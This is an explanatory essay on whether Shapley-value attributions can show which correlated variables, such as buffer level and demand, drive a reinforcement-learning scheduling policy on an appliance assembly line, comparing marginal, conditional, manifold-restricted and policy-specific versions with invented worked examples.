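# Can feature attributions show which correlated plant variables drive an industrial control policy?

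## The plant, the policy and two meanings of influence

A learned control policy is a trained function that takes the current state of a plant and returns an action, such as which product to make next or how far to open a valve. The function is usually a neural network, and engineers can learn very little about a decision from its parameters, so some use attributions. An attribution is a score that assigns part of one output of a trained function to one of its inputs. The two families in common use are Shapley values, which divide an output among the inputs by a rule from cooperative game theory, and gradient methods, which start from the slope of the output with respect to each input.

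Suppose a policy that schedules an assembly line starts a batch of product 5 when the buffer holds little of it and the stations downstream need many units. Did the low buffer or the high demand make the policy do so? The answer could be a pair of scores, one for each variable. However, low buffers and high demand nearly always occur together on such a line, so past records may not separate their effects. The phrase "make the policy do so" also has two readings, which can give opposite answers for the same policy in the same state.

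### A line with a buffer in the middle

*Reinforcement Learning for Two-Stage Permutation Flow Shop Scheduling* (Müller, Grumbach and Kattenstroth, 2024) presents a policy of this kind for a household appliance line at Miele, a German manufacturer. A single pre-assembly station makes eight types of semi-finished product, one type at a time. Four final assembly stations turn these into appliances, each following a schedule that planners fixed in advance. A buffer with limited room holds the semi-finished products between the two stages. If a final station needs a type that has run out, it sits idle until pre-assembly delivers more. Switching types too often adds setup effort at pre-assembly. The policy has to avoid idle time first and setup effort second, and it can choose only the order in which pre-assembly makes the eight types.

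Reinforcement learning trains such a scheduler by trial and error. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out the standard vocabulary. An agent (the learning program) receives the state, a list of features that describe the current situation, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Training looks for a policy that maximises the reward summed over time. A policy is deterministic if it maps each state to one action, and stochastic if it maps each state to a probability for every action. For the Miele line, the environment was a discrete-event simulation, a program that models the line one event at a time. The action is one of the eight product types, and choosing type 5 makes pre-assembly produce a lot of 50 units of product 5.

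Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI*, later applied attribution methods to a policy for this line, and they list the state variables that it reads. Each of the eight product types has four:

- the demand for it over the next 24 hours;
- the demand for it to the end of the planning period, which is one working week;
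- its buffer duration, meaning how long the stock of that type will last if pre-assembly makes no more of it;
- a flag that equals 1 if it was the last type made, and 0 otherwise.

One further number gives the fill level of the whole buffer relative to its capacity, which brings the total to 33.

The reward also gives a first idea of what a well-trained policy might rely on. It penalizes what Fischer and colleagues call criticality, the 24-hour demand for a type divided by its buffer duration. There are further penalties for setup effort and for any type's duration dropping below 30 minutes. Criticality is not among the 33 inputs. A policy can reconstruct it from demand and duration, but it might do nearly as well using only one of them, since a type with high demand usually has a short duration. The reward therefore doesn't show which variable the policy relies on, and finding out requires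 examining the policy.

### Why the variables move together

Some of the correlation comes from how the variables are calculated. Both demand variables measure net demand, which is gross demand (what the downstream stations need in a period) minus the stock already in the buffer. To use invented numbers, if final assembly needs 300 units of product 5 in the next 24 hours and the buffer holds 100, net demand is 200. Adding another 100 units to the buffer lowers net demand to 100, even though final assembly still needs 300. Other variables are also linked by their definitions. The fill level is the sum of the stocks of all eight types, and exactly one of the eight flags can equal 1 once production is under way. Buffer duration depends on final assembly's schedules as well as on the stock, so a burst of orders shortens it before any units leave the buffer.

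Stock also obeys a flow balance:

next stock = stock + production − consumption

A lot adds 50 units to the stock of a product type, final assembly withdraws units as its schedules require, and whatever is left carries over. The stock therefore cannot change arbitrarily from one decision to the next, and neither can anything that planners calculate from it. Net demand to the end of the week is the remaining gross demand minus the stock. When final assembly takes one unit of product 5, both quantities fall by one, so net demand stays the same. Only production by pre-assembly lowers net demand, and it raises the stock at the same time.

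Rescaled values from Fischer and colleagues' dataset illustrate that the link between demand and buffer duration can be strong or weak. In three decisions for product 8 that follow a switch away from product 5, 24-hour demand falls from 0.191 to 0.175 to 0.159, while buffer duration rises from 0.174 to 0.200 to 0.222. In four decisions that all continue product 5, demand falls from 0.268 to 0.227, but duration rises only from 0.302 to 0.310 and then stays constant. Comparing products also does little to separate the effects of demand and buffer level. Product 5, which the policy made most often, had both the lowest average buffer and the highest average demand, and the four products the policy never made had mostly full buffers and no demand for the next 24 hours.

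The remaining source of correlation is the policy itself, because today's buffer largely results from its earlier choices. If a policy makes product 5 in long runs, the flag for product 5 will coincide in the data with a growing stock of product 5 and shrinking stocks of everything else. A policy that alternated between types on the same orders would produce a much weaker pattern. Lot size also affects the buffer. Müller, Grumbach and Sabatelli (2024) give an example in *Smaller Batches, Bigger Gains?*, their follow-up study of the Miele line. With lots of 50, a need for 51 units forces pre-assembly to make 100, and 49 units go into the buffer with no immediate use.

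That study also gives indirect evidence of how much policies for one plant can differ. The researchers trained ten agents for each lot size on a single dataset. With lots of 20, all ten agents found plans without idle time, but the setup effort ranged from 147 to 239. Setup effort depends on the sequence of types, so the agents cannot all have sequenced the lots the same way, and the stock of each type must have followed different paths under identical orders. The study does not report correlations between state variables, so it is unknown how much these correlations differed between agents.

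Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the general reason. They describe an environment by a structural causal model, which is a set of equations, one for each variable, stating how its value follows from its direct causes and from outside factors, together with a probability distribution over those outside factors. A policy supplies the equation for the action. Replace the policy and every other equation stays the same, but the joint distribution of all the variables changes. In their toy inventory, stock is either full or empty and the manager either orders or does not. The manager orders when the stock is empty and refrains when it is full on nine days in ten. Under a replacement policy that they examine, the shop orders exactly when the stock is full. The correlation between stock and orders has changed sign, and the equation for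 the next day's stock has not changed at all. (The toy's error term makes this odd policy the more profitable one.)

This matters for computing attributions because a correlation between buffer and demand in one policy's logs depends on both the policy and the plant. Retraining the policy can change that correlation even if nobody has changed the machines.

### The causal graph of one decision

Bareinboim and colleagues turn a structural causal model into a causal diagram by drawing an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the equation for the second. In the diagram for product 5, orders come from outside because planners fix the final assembly schedules beforehand. Orders and stock each have arrows to net demand and buffer duration. The action has arrows from net demand and buffer duration, from the corresponding variables of the other seven types, and from the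 fill level and the flags. It has arrows to the next set of flags and to the next stock, which also depends on the present stock and on consumption. The pattern repeats at the next decision.

Demand also affects the action through an action mask that Müller and colleagues apply to the policy. The mask removes any product type that final assembly no longer requires before the end of the week. It restricts the agent's choices and is not part of the state vector that the network takes as input, so an attribution computed on the network alone misses the effect of demand through the mask.

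The diagram shows where each correlation comes from. Stock and net demand correlate because stock is a cause of net demand. The flag for product 5 correlates with the stock of product 5 because the previous action is a cause of both. Neither correlation shows which variable the policy's network uses.

Asking about use, or any kind of influence, requires the idea of an intervention. Intervening on a variable means setting its value, whereas observing a value means selecting the occasions on which the variable happened to have it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator as a notation for interventions. The expression do(stock = 100) stands for a world in which someone replaces the equation that normally determines the stock with the value 100 and leaves all the other equations unchanged.

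Observing an action (seeing) and imposing it (doing) can give very different results. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine a clinic with two treatments, where physicians give treatment 0 only to the oldest fifth of the patients. Nobody in that fifth recovers under either treatment, so the clinic's records show a recovery rate of zero under treatment 0, and treatment 1 looks better. But if the clinic gave treatment 0 to everyone, 40 per cent would recover, more than if it gave everyone treatment 1. The recorded rates are misleading because they also depend on which patients received each treatment.

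It is easy to make the same mistake with logs from a scheduling policy. Suppose an engineer looks up all the hours in which the buffer of product 5 was low. Those hours will tend to follow a surge in orders or a long stretch of pre-assembly work on product 8, so the policy's choices reflect these conditions as well as the low stock. If the engineer instead took units of product 5 out of the buffer on an ordinary afternoon, only the stock and what follows from it would change.

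### Input influence and plant influence

An engineer can intervene in a control system by changing either the plant or the input to the policy. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes the true features of an object from the numbers given to the algorithm. Normally the two coincide, but an engineer can feed the algorithm a different number, which changes the input and leaves the real object as it is.

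The *input influence* of a state variable is the change in the policy's action when the value the policy reads for that variable changes and its other inputs stay fixed. The *plant influence* of a physical quantity is the change in the policy's action when the quantity itself changes and everything that depends on it responds. On the Miele line, an engineer who overwrites the buffer duration of product 5 just before the network reads it tests input influence. An engineer who removes a pallet of product 5 from the buffer tests plant influence, because the removal changes the buffer duration and also raises net demand, and the policy reads both.

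Three made-up rules, with invented numbers, show how much the two meanings of influence can differ. To keep the arithmetic simple, the policy reads the stock of product 5 in units. Gross demand for product 5 is 300 and the buffer holds 200, so net demand is 100. The test lowers the buffer level to 100, either only in the policy's input or on the shop floor. Physically removing the stock raises net demand to 200.

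| The policy starts a lot of product 5 if | Before the change | Only the buffer number in the input falls to 100 | 100 units really leave the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| net demand is above 150 | no lot | no lot | lot |
| buffer level is below 150 | no lot | lot | lot |
| net demand plus buffer level is above 250 | lot | no lot | lot |

Under the rule that uses net demand alone, the buffer level has no input influence because the rule doesn't use it, but the real stock has plant influence because it determines net demand. Under the buffer rule, changing the buffer number and changing the real stock both change the action. Under the rule that uses the sum of net demand and stock, changing the number changes the action but changing the real stock does not. The sum equals gross demand as long as gross demand exceeds the stock, so when units leave the buffer, net demand rises by the same amount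 and the sum stays the same. This policy in effect responds to orders, although orders are not among its inputs. A network trained on inputs that are tied together by arithmetic could well learn something like this rule, even though nobody would write it on purpose.

When the buffer holds 100 units and net demand is 200, the demand rule and the buffer rule both start a new lot of product 5. As long as gross demand stays at 300, the two rules choose the same action in every state, because net demand is above 150 exactly when the buffer is below 150. They therefore can't be told apart from a log recorded under constant orders, however long it is. The answer to the opening question depends on whether it is about the rule's inputs or the stock on the floor. If it is about the inputs, the answer is the demand figure for the demand rule and the buffer figure for the buffer rule. If it is about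 the stock, the answer is the same for both, because neither rule would have started the lot with 100 more units in the buffer. In the plant, the rules can choose differently only when orders change. For example, if gross demand rises to 400 with 200 units in the buffer, the demand rule starts a lot and the buffer rule does not.

A question about plant influence has to name a physical quantity, and net demand is a calculated one. People on the shop floor can change it only by changing orders or stock, and the two ways of raising it by 100 need not have the same effect. In the example, if gross demand is 300 units and the buffer holds 200, extra orders for 100 units do not trigger the buffer rule, but removing 100 units of stock does.

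A claim about influence should also name a time span. Within a single decision, the stock affects the action through net demand and duration. Over several decisions, the stock also affects later actions through the lots that the policy makes or skips in response, because these change the later buffer. A shortage of product 5 on Monday can change what pre-assembly makes on Wednesday, even if it doesn't change the policy's action on Monday afternoon.

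### What each test requires

One can always test input influence by querying the policy, if it is possible to feed it a state and read its action. One feeds it the actual state, then changes one number, feeds it the changed state and compares the two actions. Janzing and colleagues point out that such a test requires only the causal knowledge that the algorithm's inputs cause its output. Causal relations outside the computer do not affect the result.

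With a stochastic policy, the tester should compare action probabilities, because two queries of the same state can return different actions by chance. (Müller and colleagues used this randomness deliberately, by having each trained agent generate 20 plans and keeping the best.) With an action mask, the tester has to decide whether a changed demand figure should reach the mask as well as the network. The altered input may also be an unvisited state, a combination of values that did not occur in training or operation. In the invented example, a buffer level of 100 with a net demand of 100 cannot occur while gross demand is 300. The policy will still return an action for that input, which is a fact about the function but may have no bearing on what the line will ever do.

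Determining plant influence requires more information, because one must know how everything downstream of the change responds. How much more depends on the causal arrows involved. The effect of stock on the Miele policy's next action requires only the formulas for net demand, duration and fill level, which engineers wrote. Effects on later decisions also require processing times, schedules and the buffer's capacity. The discrete-event simulation contains these, and its answers are right to the extent that it matches the real line. In a chemical reactor, where temperature and pressure affect each other through physics, even the effect on the next action may require a model that nobody has. Bareinboim and colleagues observe that an agent without the true equations has to carry out its interventions physically. On a working line, that could mean emptying a buffer to see what happens, which risks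 the idle time that the scheduler is meant to prevent.

Confusion between the two kinds of influence is common in the wider literature on explaining models, where it usually means mistaking an effect on a prediction for an effect on the thing predicted. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) gives the familiar example of a model that predicts drownings from ice-cream sales. Raising the sales figure makes the model predict more drownings, but selling more ice cream doesn't cause them. A control policy is simpler in one respect, because its output is an action rather than a forecast. When a changed input changes the action, the line really does make a different product. However, a change in the plant may not produce that change in the input, or may also change other inputs.

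Which kind of influence an engineer should care about depends on the purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that most applications of explanation aim at the model itself, and for those input influence is the natural target. It is what an engineer needs when checking whether the network relies on a faulty sensor, for example. But an engineer deciding whether to hold more stock of product 5 needs plant influence, because the decision depends on how the policy will behave once the stock is there.

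The sources disagree about whether attributions are causal, and the distinction explains much of the disagreement. Fischer and colleagues call their methods primarily correlative and say that such methods cannot provide evidence of causal effects. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly says that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and that they become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Janzing and colleagues, by contrast, give one version of the Shapley value a causal justification. But they mean an intervention on the numbers that enter the algorithm, whereas the 2026 survey is concerned with an external intervention on the feature itself. A score can be sound evidence about the effect of those numbers without showing what changing the stock itself would do, because the effect of stock on net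 demand lies outside the function that the score describes.

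## How Shapley values divide credit between correlated variables

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in a 1953 paper on how to divide the proceeds of cooperation. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. If the owner knows the profit for every possible set of employees, Shapley's rule determines how much to pay each one. In an attribution, the state variables replace the employees, and one output of the policy replaces the profit, for example the probability that it makes product 5 next. Unlike the company, though, the policy can't run with some of its inputs missing, so someone has to decide what its output would be in that case. When the inputs are correlated, the attribution scores depend heavily on that decision.

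### The formula

Imagine that an observer learns the state variables one at a time, in random order. With each new variable the output that the observer should expect changes, and this change is the variable's contribution in that order. Its Shapley value is the average of its contributions over all possible orders. For a policy with n state variables, the Shapley value of variable i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

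where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. Each S is a coalition, a set of variables that the observer already knows, and |S| is the number of variables in it. The coalition value v(S) is the output that the observer expects from knowing only those variables. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Two variables can be revealed in only two orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expected probability of making product 5 is 0.2 when the observer knows nothing, 0.7 when they know only the buffer level, 0.6 when they know only the demand, and 0.9 when they know both. If the buffer level comes first, it contributes 0.5 and demand adds 0.2. If demand comes first, it contributes 0.4 and the buffer level adds 0.3. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.40 for the buffer level and 0.30 for demand, which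 add up to the total increase of 0.70 from 0.2 to 0.9.

Shapley's formula is the only one that meets four conditions:

- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the output expected when nothing is known.
- *Symmetry*: two variables that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- *Dummy*: a variable that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
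- *Additivity*: if one output is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.

A policy with several possible actions has several outputs. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves that any rule meeting the four conditions must treat each output separately. The Miele policy has 33 state variables and eight product types, so a single decision has 264 scores. Because the eight probabilities always sum to 1, additivity also implies that each variable's eight scores sum to zero. For example, if a low buffer of product 5 raises the probability of product 5, it must lower the probability of at least one other product.

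The number of coalitions doubles with each added variable and reaches about 8.6 billion with 33 variables, so software works from a sample. KernelSHAP, a common procedure, fits a weighted regression to the sampled coalitions, and the regression's coefficients approximate the Shapley values.

### Two ways to fill in an unknown variable

The four conditions determine how to divide the coalition values but not how to obtain them. The two common methods both keep the variables in the coalition at their values in the state being explained, but differ in where they get the values of the other variables.

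The marginal coalition value is

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

where f is the policy's output, x_S are the known values, and X_rest are the remaining variables, drawn without regard to the known ones. Suppose the observer knows only that the buffer of product 5 holds 100 units. To compute the marginal value, one takes every state in the log, overwrites its buffer level with 100, leaves everything else as it was, runs the policy on each altered state and averages the outputs. The unknown variables come from the same logged state, so they keep their correlations with one another. The procedure breaks only the link between the known and the unknown variables.

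The conditional coalition value is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The conditional expectation averages the policy's outputs over the logged states in which the buffer held 100 units. Demand is usually high when the buffer is this low, so the average reflects both the low buffer and the high demand.

If the known and unknown variables are independent, the two averages agree. Otherwise they generally differ, and so do the Shapley values computed from them.

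The conditional version is also much harder to compute. Chen and colleagues give the example of conditioning on a height of 5.879 feet, which may match nobody in the data except the person whose prediction is being explained. A state with 33 numbers, many of them decimals, has the same problem. Analysts can accept near matches, assume that the variables are Gaussian, or train a second model to predict the missing values or the expected output directly. Errors in these approximations carry over to the scores and are hard to measure, because the true conditional expectations are known only in simple synthetic cases.

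The name "SHAP" doesn't show whether somebody used conditional or marginal Shapley values. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with conditional expectations and then approximated these by assuming the variables are independent. KernelSHAP therefore computes marginal values in practice, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). DeepSHAP, which passes contributions backwards through a neural network, also approximates marginal values. TreeSHAP, which is for models built from decision trees, lets the user choose either version.

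### A linear policy with two correlated inputs

A linear score is simple enough to work through completely. Let b be the buffer level of product 5 and d its demand. Both are standardised, so each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They are jointly Gaussian with correlation r. The policy's preference for making product 5 is

f = w_b·b + w_d·d

and a weight of zero means that the policy doesn't use that variable.

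The marginal Shapley values are w_b·b for the buffer and w_d·d for demand. When only the buffer is known, demand averages to zero, and the buffer contributes w_b·b whether it is added before or after demand.

For the conditional values, one needs to know what each variable implies about the other. With Gaussian variables, an observer who knows b expects d to be r·b, and one who knows d expects b to be r·d. The four coalition values are then:

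- nothing known: 0
- only b known: w_b·b + w_d·r·b
- only d known: w_d·d + w_b·r·d
- both known: w_b·b + w_d·d

Averaging demand's contribution over the two orders gives

φ(d) = w_d·d + (r/2)(w_b·d − w_d·b)

and the buffer's value is the same expression with the roles exchanged. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives this formula and draws attention to the second term. It moves credit from one variable to the other, and it does not vanish when the policy ignores one of them.

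In an invented example, a policy uses only the buffer, with w_b = −1, w_d = 0 and r = −0.9. In the state to explain, stock is low (b = −1.5) and demand is high (d = 1.4), and the policy's score is 1.5. The marginal method assigns 1.5 to the buffer and 0 to demand. The conditional method assigns 0.87 to the buffer and 0.63 to demand, although the policy does not use demand. If demand were 1.8, the score would still be 1.5, but the conditional method would assign more to demand (0.81) than to the buffer (0.69).

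A second policy uses only demand, with w_b = 0 and w_d = 1. Its score in the original state is 1.4. The marginal values are 0 for the buffer and 1.4 for demand, and the conditional values are 0.675 and 0.725. The marginal values clearly distinguish the two policies, but the conditional values are split fairly evenly for both. In the limit where the correlation is −1 and d = −b, the conditional formula gives each variable exactly half of the score whatever the weights are, so the conditional values cannot show which variable the policy uses.

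### The case for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version with an argument about interventions. They say that to measure how a known value affects the output, one should set that input and let the others vary as they normally would. In Pearl's notation, the coalition value should be E[ f | do(X_S = x_S) ]. Because a program's inputs do not cause one another, setting one does not change the distribution of the others, so the do-expression equals the marginal average. The conditional average also includes what can be inferred about the unknown inputs from the known value.

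Their example has two bits that are always equal, each being 0 or 1 half the time, and a function that returns the first bit. Conditional Shapley values give the second bit a nonzero score, while marginal Shapley values give it zero. The nonzero score is consistent with the dummy condition, which applies to coalition values and not to the function itself. Learning the second bit reveals the first and so changes the expected output, which means the second bit does contribute in the game that the conditional method sets up.

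The buffer rule from the invented example of product 5 has the same structure. Suppose gross demand stays at 300 and the log contains only two states, equally often: a buffer of 100 with a net demand of 200, and a buffer of 200 with a net demand of 100. The output is 1 if a rule starts a new lot and 0 if it doesn't. We want to explain the output in the low-buffer state, where all three rules start a lot.

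| The policy starts a lot if | Marginal: buffer | Marginal: demand | Conditional: buffer | Conditional: demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| net demand is above 150 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| buffer level is below 150 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| net demand plus buffer level is above 250 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The conditional scores of the demand rule and the buffer rule are identical because the rules choose the same action in every logged state, and the conditional method uses only the policy's outputs in those states. The marginal method distinguishes the rules because it also uses the policy's outputs for combinations of variable values outside the log.

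Janzing and colleagues have the better argument about input influence. An input that the policy ignores always has a marginal value of zero, but an input that the policy uses can also get zero. In the linear example, a buffer at its mean gets zero however large its weight is, because the score measures how far the buffer's current value moves the output from its average. A marginal value is also an average over many coalitions, so in a nonlinear policy it may not equal the effect of any single change that an engineer might try.

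Janzing and colleagues' numerical evidence is weaker than their argument. They simulated linear functions of three and ten correlated Gaussian features and fitted linear models to smartphone motion data. They then compared both kinds of Shapley value with a "true" attribution, defined as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. Marginal values came closer, but for a linear function this true attribution is the marginal Shapley value, so the result gives no reason to prefer marginal values to anyone who doubts that it is the right target.

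Rozenfeld also objects to the causal assumptions behind conditional Shapley values. Some Shapley variants follow a causal graph and count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. With two variables, the conditional values are exactly the average of two such calculations, one in which the buffer causes demand and one in which demand causes the buffer. On the Miele line, stock affects net demand within a single decision but not the reverse, so one of the two calculations assumes a causal link that doesn't exist. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional approach is fundamentally flawed, which seems too strong. The argument is a good reason not to read conditional scores as causal effects, but measuring how well a demand figure predicts the policy's action doesn't require a causal link.

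### The trouble with unvisited states

The third rule in the table shows a drawback of the marginal method. This rule starts a lot in both logged states, so its recorded behaviour doesn't vary. Even so, the marginal method gives the buffer −1/4 and demand +1/4. Both scores come from one query, in which the method pairs a known buffer of 100 with a net demand of 100 from the other logged state. The sum is then 200, and the rule starts no lot. This combination can't occur while gross demand is 300.

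Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland object to marginal values on these grounds. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports their argument that, in risk management, such queries can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated variables. Christopher Frye and colleagues also object to impossible data points, and they proposed ways to train models that keep the queries realistic. A network's output may be arbitrary for inputs far from its training data.

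Kumar and colleagues show that the problem is almost unavoidable when one input is a formula of others. In their example, a model's third feature is the product of its first two. When the first two are known and the third comes from another record, the third almost never equals their product. The Miele policy has several inputs of this kind, including the fill level and net demand, so many of the queries in a marginal calculation will use states in which these inputs don't match the variables they are calculated from.

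Someone can also design a model to mislead KernelSHAP. Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminate on a protected attribute for realistic inputs but not for the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP generates. The resulting scores made the classifiers look fair.

How much this undermines input influence depends on why the engineer wants to know. If the engineer is worried about a fault that corrupts only the buffer figure, the unvisited states are the relevant ones, because such a fault would produce exactly these mismatches. If the engineer wants to know how the policy acts during a normal week, its outputs for mismatched inputs matter much less. Unvisited states may also be visited later. A buffer of 100 with a net demand of 100 is impossible at a gross demand of 300 but ordinary at 200, so the −1/4 reflects a real risk that when orders fall, the third rule will stop making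 product 5 even with a half-empty buffer. A query with two products both flagged as the last one made reveals no such risk, because no change in orders could produce that state.

### What the conditional method leaves to the analyst

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22 because they find a serious fault in the conditional one too. Conditional scores are hard to estimate, and they also depend on which variables the analyst lists. Suppose a policy has features A and B, and the analyst adds an exact copy of B called C. Anyone who knows B already knows C, so the scores change even though the policy's behaviour and every coalition value stay the same.

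With the invented probabilities from the start of this section, buffer and demand score 0.40 and 0.30 when they are the only players. Adding a copy of the buffer figure lowers demand's score to about 0.27 and gives the buffer and its copy about 0.22 each, or 0.43 together. Demand's score falls because, in a random order of three, demand is less likely to come before both the buffer figure and its copy, so much of the information it provides is more often already available.

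Production line data can easily contain nearly duplicate variables. On the last day of the planning week, the Miele policy's two demand figures for a product cover the same orders, so demand enters the Shapley calculation as two nearly identical variables. This duplication alone could raise demand's combined conditional score.

A conditional score can be positive for a variable that the policy never receives. For a test of input influence, this fault is more serious than the marginal method's use of unvisited states, because a marginal score at least reflects something the policy does with its inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* demonstrated the fault with health survey data from 25,535 people. The researchers trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional Shapley values gave credit to body mass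 index, which the model did not use, because it correlates with the other features.

### Choosing by purpose

The same paper proposes choosing between marginal and conditional Shapley values according to their purpose. It describes marginal values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data", and supports this with an experiment for each.

In the first, the researchers trained a logistic regression on loans to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This too follows largely from the set-up, because the model is linear on the log-odds scale and so replacing the features at the top of the marginal ranking with their averages changes the output most. Still, replacing inputs and observing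 the output is a direct test of input influence, and the conditional ranking did worse because some of the features it ranked highly had little or no effect on the model.

The second experiment used gene activity in leukaemia patients. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because the conditional values also gave credit to genes the model had dropped. This is useful for a biologist looking for candidate genes to test. But marginal values did about as well when the researchers used a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours.

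The gene example doesn't carry over well to a control policy. The biologist's model is an imperfect stand-in for a mechanism in the patient, and the biologist wants to understand that mechanism. In a scheduler's log, the policy itself produced the actions, and an engineer can query it directly. Conditional values have a different use on the shop floor. If a planner sees only a demand screen and wants to predict what pre-assembly will make next, these values describe how informative that screen is.

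*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, published in July 2026, says that every method of this kind defines importance through assumptions, and that the definition of the coalition value is often the most consequential of them. It does not pick a best approach, but it endorses earlier advice from Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi that any paper reporting Shapley values should name the version used. Its literature search ended with 2024, apart from one later paper, so it does not assess the newest work on policies, where researchers must also choose how to define the coalition value.

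### Keeping the queries near real states

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes a compromise called ManifoldShap. It starts with the marginal procedure, discards the queries that fall outside a region Z of plausible states, and averages over the rest. The coalition value is E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z ]. An analyst can define Z as the states above some probability density, or train a classifier to separate real states from artificial ones.

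The researchers tested ManifoldShap on two variables with a correlation of 0.85 and a function that returns the first. Marginal Shapley values ranked the first variable higher for all 500 test points. ManifoldShap ranked the unused second variable higher for 4 per cent of the points, and conditional Shapley values did so for more than 30 per cent. The researchers then made the function depend on the second variable, but only outside the region that holds 99.9 per cent of the data. The change was undetectable on real data, but marginal values now ranked the second variable higher for more than half the points. ManifoldShap did so for about 10 per cent, the lowest share among the methods compared.

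A second test used records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. The classifier relied only on race for realistic inputs and only on two made-up columns, correlated with race, for unrealistic ones. Marginal and conditional Shapley values both ranked a made-up column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked a made-up column first.

Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off in the size of the region. A large region gives values close to marginal values, which are sensitive to odd behaviour far from the data. A small region reduces that sensitivity but lets the correlations affect the values again. In the two-state log, if only the logged states count as plausible, a known net demand of 200 permits only a buffer of 100, so the buffer rule gets 1/4 and 1/4, just as with conditional values. The compromise works when the correlation is strong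 but imperfect, because the log then contains some states in which buffer and demand depart from their usual relationship. It doesn't help when an exact formula links the two, because the log then contains no such states.

### Versions made for policies

Daniel Beechey and colleagues developed SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning) for learned policies. Beechey and Şimşek (2025) write in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* that SVERL can explain the probability of an action, the reward the agent will go on to collect, and a prediction of that reward.

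SVERL defines the coalition value for an action as the policy's average probability of choosing it over all states that agree with the known variables, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it. This is the conditional version, with the policy's own long-run behaviour as the data. It never queries an unvisited state, but it shares the conditional version's weakness. For the buffer rule and the two-state log, it would credit demand with 1/4.

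The explanation of future reward measures the value of information at one decision, which neither input influence nor plant influence captures. The agent cannot see some variables at that decision, so it acts there on the averaged probabilities and follows its normal policy everywhere else. The coalition value is the total reward expected from then on. For a scheduler, this would measure how much the penalties for idle time and setups would grow if it had to make Monday's first decision without the buffer figures.

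Exact SVERL values require an average over all states for each of the 2^n coalitions. The 2025 paper's method, FastSVERL, replaces both the averaging and the enumeration of coalitions with trained networks. One network receives a state in which an impossible value marks the hidden variables, and it learns to predict the policy's action probability. Different states look the same once some variables are hidden, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average probability across those states, which is the coalition value. The other network takes a full state and an action and outputs all the Shapley values at once. It is trained to make the scores in each sampled coalition add up to that coalition's contribution, and a final correction spreads any remaining gap equally so that efficiency holds. Beechey and Şimşek prove that both networks recover the exact values for states the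 policy visits, provided that the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best solution. Their proof does not establish whether a conditional score is the right thing to approximate.

SILVER, a 2025 framework by Li, Siddique and Cao, uses Shapley values to turn a neural policy into a simpler one that people can read. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extend it to Atari games with many actions and explicitly adopt the SVERL definition to account for correlated features. They compute a vector of Shapley values for each sampled state and sort the vectors into as many clusters as there are actions. They then find points on the borders between clusters, translate these back into states, and run the original policy on those states to see which actions it chooses. Finally, they fit a decision tree or a regression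 to the results to produce the readable policy. For Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, the procedure yields 36 border points.

Querying the original policy for the action guards against wrong labels, but the tree can still split on the wrong variable. If buffer and demand nearly always move together, a tree can separate the border points equally well by either, and the conditional scores used to select the points do not favour the variable that the policy uses. An engineer applying the method to a scheduling network that uses only the buffer could get a tree with the rule "if demand is high, make product 5". The tree would predict the network's choices well until orders changed.

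### One policy, two sets of scores

Conditional scores can change while the policy stays the same. In the earlier example of a linear policy that uses only the buffer, the state was b = −1.5 and d = 1.4. Under steady orders the correlation was −0.9, and the conditional values were 0.87 for the buffer and 0.63 for demand. If the plant then takes on customers whose orders vary more, and the correlation weakens to −0.5 while the means and standard deviations stay the same, the same policy in the same state gets 1.15 for the buffer and 0.35 for demand. A manager who compared the two reports might conclude that the policy had learned to rely less on demand, although it never used demand at all.

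SVERL scores behave the same way, because the states a policy visits depend on the orders, the machines and the policy itself. Beechey and Şimşek treat this partly as a data problem. Logs from an earlier policy, or from a phase of training with more random actions, contain the wrong mix of states for explaining the current policy, so their method has to account for the difference.

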